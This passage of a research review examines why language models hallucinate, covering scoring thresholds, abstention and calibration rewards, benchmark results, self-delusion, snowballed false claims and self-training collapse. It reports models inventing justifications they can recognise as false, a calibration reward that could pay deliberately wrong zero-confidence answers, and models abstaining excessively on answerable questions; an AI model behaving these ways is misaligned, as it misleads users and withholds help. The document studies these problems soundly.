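The September 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by ignoring the instruction and answering.

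Some human exams, including India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, deduct points for errors. Researchers have also penalised errors in specialised hallucination tests, but usually without telling the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to include a stated threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does better under a high penalty and one that answers more freely does better under a low penalty, so the ranking depends on a choice that isn't disclosed to the model. A single model can adapt to every threshold that is stated, an ability they call behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

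A penalty works as intended only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Suppose a model is 95% sure of each answer in a set, but only 75% of them are right. Some post-trained models have been about this overconfident in their near-certain answers. At a threshold of 0.9, answering would earn 0.5 points per question by the model's own estimate but would actually lose 1.5.

High thresholds can also reward a model for never answering. If a model is right 85% of the time but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, answering every question earns an average of −0.5 points at a threshold of 0.9, while replying "I don't know" every time earns 0.

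### From benchmarks to training

The third step of the argument, that developers optimise for benchmarks, is harder to establish. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, also list right-or-wrong evaluation among the sources of hallucination. But a reward in reinforcement learning acts on a model's answers directly, whereas a benchmark can affect them only by influencing which version a developer releases or which training method the developer keeps. As evidence of this influence, Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the benchmarks in the survey. This shows that the companies pay attention to the scores, but not that they chose a model that guesses over one that abstains.

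The evidence about training rewards is much stronger. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) trained two chat models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version of each model received a right-or-wrong reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Another version received a three-way reward, in which abstaining earned 0 instead of −1. The three-way reward is the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5.

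In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average for the group of answers sampled for the same question, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers:

| Reward | Advantage: correct | Advantage: abstention | Advantage: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Three-way | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |

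If the group had no correct answers, the right-or-wrong reward would be the same for every sample and would cause no change. A group with a correct answer discourages abstention, and no group encourages it, so abstention gradually disappears. The three-way reward encourages abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. (Wei and colleagues describe every group that contains both abstentions and a correct answer as discouraging abstention, but the example shows that this isn't always so.)

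They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of questions, without access to documents. These are the averages:

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
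| Qwen2.5 7B, right-or-wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The comparison changes only the reward, so it is strong evidence that a right-or-wrong reward causes guessing. This reward does not always increase total errors. When Llama could consult retrieved documents, it raised accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2% and lowered errors from 54.1% to 47.7%, though Llama still almost never abstained. In the same setting, the three-way reward lowered errors to 18.8%, with an accuracy of 44.4%.

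Models can also learn to guess without any reward. When Wei and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, Llama stopped abstaining and was wrong 75.2% of the time when given no documents. Every training example contained an answer, so none showed the model when to abstain. In these experiments, right-or-wrong grading was therefore sufficient to cause guessing but not necessary.

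### Lost refusals in mathematics

Reinforcement learning on solvable problems can make a model attempt unsolvable ones. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics and then gave them questions with no answer, such as word problems with a necessary fact removed. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. After training, refusals fell for every model on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

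The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. The table compares the two kinds of training for the Qwen2.5-7B base model:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 1% | 81% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 1% | 94% |
| Accuracy, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% | 88% |
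| Accuracy, competition mathematics (AMC 2023) | 55% | 47% |

The reward was still either 0 or 1, but "I don't know" was now the right answer to some questions. Adding a few such questions can therefore restore refusals without a penalty for errors. The same mixture did not work for a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, which refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems and did not improve much until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mixture.

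The gain on factual questions is hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues tested only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. All their answerable test questions were about mathematics. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the training data and found that about 13% of the supposedly unanswerable problems were not valid examples. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded refusing problems that had a solution.

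### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. They subtracted a penalty, the Brier score, from the usual reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. It is highest when the stated confidence equals $p$, and it then comes to $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average and stating 95% earns −0.33. A right-or-wrong reward would pay 0.3 in both cases.

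Damani and colleagues warn that a model trained only for calibration could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would make its confidence perfectly accurate. A logarithmic penalty on confidence can encourage the same behavior even when correct answers are also rewarded. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, then earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

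In the main experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model could not be sure of every answer. They also tested it on six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
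|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. The remaining error of 0.37 equals the model's share of wrong answers, as would be expected if its stated confidence were almost 100% every time. That confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reward does not depend on stated confidence, so it did not train the model to make its estimates useful.

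The new reward accounted for most of the improvement. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of just 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis. The classifier's results show that a developer could also get much of the benefit by training a second model to judge the first one's answers, but would then have to run both.

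This training lowered the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers to HotpotQA questions but did not make its answers more accurate, so it helps only users who read the confidence figure. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the model remained overconfident and sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

### When abstention becomes excessive

Models trained to abstain can stop answering questions that they could get right. Wei and colleagues compared their three-way reward with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in repeated attempts. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, Llama solved 83.0% of the problems before R-Tuning and 2.4% afterwards, when it abstained on 91.3%. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%, so the drop came from how R-Tuning teaches abstention rather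 than from abstention training in general.

The three-way reward can also teach a model to abstain on every question. This happened to some of the models that Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Early in training, most of the groups of answers in which the reward for abstaining mattered contained only abstentions and wrong answers, so nearly every update favoured abstaining. Once a model always abstained, every answer in a group had the same reward, so the model stopped learning.

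Their alternative, KARL, checks whether any sampled answer to a question is correct. If one is, abstaining counts as an error; if none is, abstaining earns +1. An early stage of training uses the right-or-wrong reward on part of the data, so that the model learns to answer more questions before it learns when to stop. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
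|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Whether the third model is too cautious, as Gao and colleagues describe it, depends on how accurate answers must be to be worth giving. Compared with the second model, it gave 21 fewer correct answers and 32 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The answers it withheld would have been right about 40% of the time, and the three-way reward makes answering worthwhile only above 50%. The comparison with KARL supports their criticism better, because KARL answered 13 more questions per 100 than the third model and about 60% of those additional answers were right.

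KARL can also encourage bad guesses. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight samples will contain at least one correct answer 57% of the time. Training would then penalise abstaining on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

Developers can adjust a model's caution by changing the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $a$, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values for Llama with retrieved documents, and tested the results on CRAG:

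| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they judge the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0. If the final score also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would win by 51.6 to 49.2. The right setting depends on how much an error harms the user. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors, and that moderate values worked best with larger models.

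Adapting the reward to each question may avoid the need for a fixed threshold, though the gains so far are modest. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the other answers sampled for the same question. This method beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 question sets without lowering accuracy.

### Frontier models on tests that penalise errors

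Some tests now count errors and abstentions separately. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's score on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

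In the first results that Artificial Analysis (2025) published, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy but was not the least likely to guess. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%, less than a third of the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Only four of 40 models had an index above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

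Scores have since risen quickly. The table combines those early results with figures that Artificial Analysis published in spring 2026, Artificial Analysis in the summer and Artificial Analysis by early October. The share of wrong answers follows from the index and the accuracy, and "neither" includes abstentions:

| Model | Period | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 13 |
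| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Summer 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy in the spring but third on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). When it did not give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 86% of the time.

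By early October, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48. No model was more than 68% accurate, so Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most about 14% of the questions.

Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with 41% for Gemini 3 Pro, and better knowledge explains much of the difference. If Claude Fable 5.1 had guessed as often as Gemini 3 Pro when it didn't have the right answer, it would have been wrong on about 28%. The further drop to 22% came from less guessing. We can't tell from these scores whether the developers reduced guessing by changing their rewards, their training examples or something else.

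The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A small model can achieve such a low rate by declining almost every question it would otherwise get wrong, even if it can answer very few questions correctly.

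## Generating without correction from outside

When a chatbot answers an ordinary question, usually nothing checks the answer before the user reads it. Each token the model generates becomes part of the context for later tokens, so an early mistake can influence everything that follows.

### The decoupling argument

Corrective feedback is a signal that depends on whether outputs are right, or cover the valid range, and that can change later outputs. A program that runs a model's code and adds the error message to the context provides corrective feedback on accuracy. A model is decoupled from a property when no corrective feedback on that property reaches it. Decoupling could lead to both confident error and mode collapse as follows:

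- Whether an answer is true depends on the facts, and whether a set of answers is varied enough depends on the range of valid answers. Both are outside the model.
- After training ends, a model's outputs depend only on its weights, its context and random sampling.
- If nothing that depends on the facts or the valid range enters the context, a false statement or a missing mode produces no signal that could change later outputs.
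- The model's own tendencies then decide what it generates, and nothing corrects them when they are wrong or narrow.

This general form is a reconstruction. Its parts come from researchers who were studying narrower problems, such as imitation, long calculations and repetitive text.

*I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (Barros, 2025) compares language models with human perception. Both fill gaps with predictions. A person who sees a figure in a dark room can turn on the light, but a model without a database or other external check cannot confirm or refute its guess. The essay offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments.

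The argument is too strong as it stands, because training can store the results of past feedback in a model's weights. A model that learned the capital of France in pretraining will keep giving it correctly, just as a pocket calculator gives correct answers without feedback. The argument therefore matters most where the model lacks that stored knowledge, or where generating text introduces new errors. It also isn't enough to predict which way a model will drift, since a model without outside feedback could become too varied as easily as too uniform. Predicting the direction requires an account of how the model's own outputs push it that way.

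Feedback on accuracy does not measure variety. Tests that find bugs in a program do not show whether the model solves every problem by the same method, and neither does a reward that scores each answer separately.

### A choice mistaken for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates one such mechanism with a small game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was in it. In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

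The model predicts the expert's games perfectly well. When the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right. Now suppose that the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random, in the proportions it learned. If it picks box 1 and then applies Bayes' rule as before,

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{open 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

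The model comes to predict with certainty that whichever box it picks contains the prize, but it is right only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because it depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice depends only on a random number, so it provides no evidence.

Statisticians call the two cases conditioning, which means observing that a variable has some value, and intervention, which means setting it to that value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the example of a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, and therefore about how much rain to expect, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about either.

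Researchers write an intervention as $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$. To calculate its effect, they leave out the factor that describes how the variable normally gets its value, which here is the expert's rule for choosing a box. The probability of a prize then stays where it started:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{open 1})) = \tfrac12$$

### When feedback has too little weight

Opening the box would expose the mistake, but a model can delude itself even when it sees the results of its choices, because the choices themselves can outweigh those results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and the other four pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

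Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, compared with any one of the others, by three (0.25/0.75). But if the imitator conditions on its own pull, it also multiplies the odds by six (0.60/0.10), because an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best. The odds double overall, so the imitator is *more* confident in arm 3 after losing than it was before the pull.

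| Result of the pull | Change in odds with conditioning | Change in odds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Win | × 18 | × 3 |
| Loss | × 2 | × ⅓ |

In one run with conditioning, the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, won five times and never tried the best arm. By the end, its odds favoured arm 3 over the best arm by about 31 billion to one. Based on the wins and losses alone, the odds would have favoured the best arm by about 20,000 to one. Another run settled mostly on a different wrong arm, and a third found the right one. With intervention, all three runs were pulling the best arm almost every time by the end.

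This is a problem for the simplest form of the decoupling argument, because the imitator received accurate feedback after every pull. To correct a model, feedback has to reach it and outweigh the evidence the model appears to get from its own outputs.

### From boxes to text

In written text, the hidden variable is the information the writer had and the model lacks. People who write that a village church dates from 1742 have usually looked up the date. If a model picks 1742 at random, its context then contains a sentence typical of someone who knows the church's history, so the model is likely to continue with confident details about the architect.

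Ortega and colleagues conclude that a language model should treat the user's words as observations and its own earlier words as interventions. Pretraining does not teach this distinction, because other people wrote the text and the model learns to condition on all of it. Post-training could teach it, since chat templates mark who wrote what and reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs.

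Self-delusion does not arise if the model has the information the expert used. If someone tells the model where the prize is, conditioning and intervention give the same prediction. The effect is also small when the context reveals nearly all the hidden information. A question about a document in the prompt should therefore carry less risk than one about an obscure church.

Exposure bias is a related problem that is easy to confuse with self-delusion. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the training text that precedes it. In use, it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes of a kind it seldom saw in training, and it may predict poorly after them. DAgger, a method from robotics and control, addresses this by having an expert specify the correct action in the situations the learner itself reaches.

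Exposure bias should shrink as a model improves, because its text becomes more like its training text, but self-delusion remains even in a model that fits its data perfectly. If the model generated both the choice of box and the discovery of the prize, the result would match the expert's records exactly, and the error would show only if a real box were opened.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles DAgger. During training, the model makes its own choice, and the expert then reveals the right one. Recorded games are not enough, because they do not show what would have happened after a different choice.

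### Errors fixed at the first token

A long answer can be wrong from its first token, without a build-up of small errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator with a certain background had ever existed, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The first token was "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time for ChatGPT and 96% for GPT-4.

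Checking whether a number is prime takes many steps, but a transformer has only one pass through its layers to produce the first token. So the answer could be wrong before the model had written anything that might mislead it. Average accuracy was 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4.

The explanations that followed contained what Zhang and colleagues call snowballed hallucinations, which are false claims that a model produces to fit its first answer even though it can identify them as false. GPT-4 gave 13 × 745 as the reason 9,677 was not prime, but that product is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 answered no. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false supporting claims in this way, and GPT-4 identified 87%. These rates may be too high, because every claim the models had to check was false, so a tendency to answer "no" would also have raised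 them.

Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. Asking the models to think step by step helped far more, cutting error rates to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. Most of the wrong answers therefore came from the models answering before they did the calculation. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong after reasoning, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

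Self-delusion would explain the snowballing, but so would a simpler mechanism that doesn't require the model to infer anything about who wrote the text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the snowballing to learned associations between sequences of words, which get stronger when the context contains a false premise or repeats a wrong answer.

### Errors that raise the error rate

Long tasks are hard even if one error has no effect on the next. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, it completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the length at which the success rate falls to one half:

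$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user gave one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong.

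Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. Qwen3 32B, the best of the seven models in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, only 14% of its attempts would have contained a mistake by then.

The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, controlling what share were wrong. With an error-free history, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This is strong evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones, because the conversation was otherwise the same.

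Making the models larger did not remove the effect, as we would expect if it comes from predicting text well. Suppose that 90% of the people who write out running totals are careful and make mistakes 1% of the time, while 10% are careless and make them 50% of the time. A model that knows only this should predict a 5.9% chance of an error at the first step. After seeing one error, it should put the chance that the writer is careless at 85% and the chance of another error at 43%. These predictions are correct for someone else's text. If the model wrote the error itself, it should treat the error as an intervention and keep its prediction at 5.9%.

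### Accuracy over the course of an answer

Errors also become more common towards the end of long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had models of several sizes write such answers, checked each claim against the web and estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from start to finish. For the Qwen3 family on one set of questions, LongFact++, the relative increases in the paper imply these figures:

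| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

In Chakrabarti's table, the largest model had the fewest unsupported claims at both the start and the end of its answers, although the paper concludes that bigger models are less reliable. The largest model's error rate grew the most in relative terms (by 153%, compared with 14% for the smallest) largely because it started so low. The paper's headline figure, a 39-fold increase in this relative growth, also depends on starting error rates. It compares a large model with a small one that was already wrong 90% of the time at the start, so the small model's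 error rate could not have risen by more than 11%.

Error rates do rise within answers, but snowballing may not be the whole cause. Models may state the best-known facts about a subject first and more obscure ones later, which would raise the error rate even if earlier claims had no effect on later ones.

Consecutive claims provide better evidence. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model made an unsupported claim about 29% of the time after a supported one and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. Using only mixed answers removes some of the effect of hard topics, but difficult facts could still cluster within an answer.

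Later errors were also harder to detect by sampling. Average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. After one invented fact, the model's samples were more consistent about the next, which is another way a wrong answer can come to look certain.

### Loops and repetition

A model's own outputs can also reduce variety within a text. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied an extreme case in which the only part of a model's input that changed was its own previous output. The input was a fixed prompt followed by a single vector, the average of all the token embeddings weighted by their next-token probabilities. At each step, the new average replaced the old one.

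In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this process either settled into a repeating sequence, such as "is it", or wandered chaotically. The outcome depended on the temperature and on a fixed vector that Jones added to the model's internal activity. The loops are attractors, states that a system keeps returning to. Jones points out that ordinary generation differs because its context keeps growing. The experiment therefore shows what a model's tendencies can produce in isolation, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots get stuck.

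Diffusion language models provide a cleaner test of cause and effect because researchers can adjust the strength of the feedback. These models refine a whole text over many denoising steps, and many feed each step's prediction of the finished text into the next step. In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of this input while holding the other settings fixed. Stronger feedback produced more repetition, and a model trained without feedback produced almost none.

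In text generated by the model ELF-B, an average of 7.28% of four-word sequences had already appeared earlier in the same text. For 95% of the comparison BBC news articles, the figure was below 1.92%. The researchers found a direction associated with repetition in the model's feedback and subtracted it at every step, which lowered the average to 4.48%.

They also found that the repetitive texts did better on a common quality score. The score measures how predictable a text is to another language model, and repeated phrases are easy to predict. A developer who used it to choose between models would therefore favour the more repetitive ones, even though the score comes from outside the generator.

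*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* reports a similar result for models that write one token at a time. As such a model starts to loop, its internal activity narrows to a few dimensions. Weakening the self-reinforcing directions kept the text stable at an entropy of 0.8 nats per token, whereas ordinary decoding typically collapsed near 2.0.

In both cases, changing the model's internal activity fixed the repetition without outside information about whether the text was varied. A lack of corrective feedback may explain why a loop continues, but the loop itself has a more specific cause, which developers can treat directly. These results concern repetition within one text, not similarity between separate answers.

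### Adding feedback from outside

If missing feedback causes errors, supplying it should reduce them, and early experiments on reasoning supported this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models of the time did not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. It cites other work in which feedback from code execution, search engines and calculators did help models correct themselves. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports, from a survey of earlier work, that models without external feedback often made their answers worse by revising them.

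One obstacle was locating the mistake. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models could repair faulty reasoning when given the location of the error. The feedback may therefore have helped by showing where the error was rather than by supplying the right answer.

A user's challenge to an answer comes from outside the model, but it is not corrective feedback if it is the same for right and wrong answers. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that merely challenging models' answers made their performance worse. For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a challenge makes it abandon 20% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 70%.

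Useful feedback can also have too little influence, as in the gambling example. In tests of moral self-correction, *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models tended to follow their own chain of thought rather than more helpful outside feedback. All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models' abilities.

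Retrieval supplies facts before the model answers, which can raise Majumdar's limit on reliability, but the model still has to use them well. In their experiments on rewards for abstaining, Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieved documents. Before reward training, the documents added 5.6 points of accuracy but did not reduce errors, because the model also abstained less often. Training with a right-or-wrong reward taught the model to use the documents better, and the trained model was 15.5 points more accurate with them than without them.

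Code execution is closer to ideal corrective feedback because the result depends on the model's own program. It can show that a program crashes or gives the wrong result for a particular input, but it only covers behaviour that someone has thought to test.

Feedback can also arrive while a model is writing. Majumdar proves that an external verifier can limit the build-up of errors by periodically checking the text and repairing mistakes. The proof assumes that the verifier is always right, which is realistic for checking some formal proofs but not most factual writing.

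Chakrabarti tried something similar, using a stronger language model as an imperfect verifier. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token by more than a set amount, the method made tokens with unusually large or small disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same. With the best setting for each of six models, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%, and the answers stayed about the same length. Applying the method only in the gaps between consecutive unsupported claims prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims.

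The effects are large, and the experiment changed neither the weights nor the prompts. But they come from a single-author preprint that reports the best of several settings. Chakrabarti argues that keeping the average disagreement fixed separates the risk of choosing a bad token from gaps in the weaker model's knowledge. This is doubtful, because the method still uses the stronger model's probability for every candidate token and could pass on that model's factual knowledge. The result supports the claim that an outside signal reduces errors, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from stopping early errors from leading to more.

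### Correction by reasoning

Reasoning models are the most serious counterexample to the decoupling argument, because they can correct themselves without outside help. When Sinha and colleagues repeated their test with Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

They suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the problem for models that did not reason, while telling them to check their answers only partly fixed it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring old mistakes rather than finding and correcting them.

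Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations within one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. In the same tests in 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

These results refute the claim that a model needs outside feedback during generation to stay accurate. Many reasoning models did receive outside feedback earlier, during reinforcement learning, when a program often checked their answers. But if defenders of the claim attribute every success to earlier feedback, no experiment could count against their argument.

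A model can correct a mistake by reasoning when the right answer follows from the prompt or from what it already knows, because it can calculate the answer another way or check it against other facts. For example, it can find its mistake about 13 × 745 by redoing the multiplication. Reasoning cannot supply a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the model's knowledge, so thinking for longer about the birthday of someone the model has never read about only produces another guess.

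The best the model can do in that case is detect that it lacks the answer. Tülu 3 did this badly, withdrawing right and wrong answers alike. But it is a small model that does not reason at length, so newer reasoning models may be better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

A reasoning model can correct its own repetition only when that repetition appears in its context. It can detect that it has used the same phrase twice in one story, but not that it has generated the same story for a thousand other users in separate conversations.

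## Training on the model's own outputs and judgements

Stories that a model repeats across separate conversations can affect later models if developers train on them. Developers may use a model's outputs as training examples for the next model, or reward a model for giving answers it already ranks highly. Both practices can make a model's outputs less varied and more often wrong, though neither always does.

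### How refitting loses variety

Suppose the original data follow a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. A developer draws $n$ examples, fits a Gaussian to them, draws $n$ new examples from the fitted model, fits again, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. The sample mean fits its own examples slightly better than the true mean does, so the estimate is too small on average by a factor of $(n-1)/n$. After $k$ rounds,

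$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}_k^2] = \Big(\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)^{k} \sigma^2$$

With $n = 100$, each round loses 1% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds an average of about 37% remains. A few runs with unusually high variance pull that average up, and the median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ would stop the average from shrinking, but the median run would still fall to about 36%.

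The centre of the distribution also drifts, because each sample mean differs a little from the last. The expected squared drift equals the variance lost, which is 63% of $\sigma^2$ after 100 rounds, so the centre typically ends up about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

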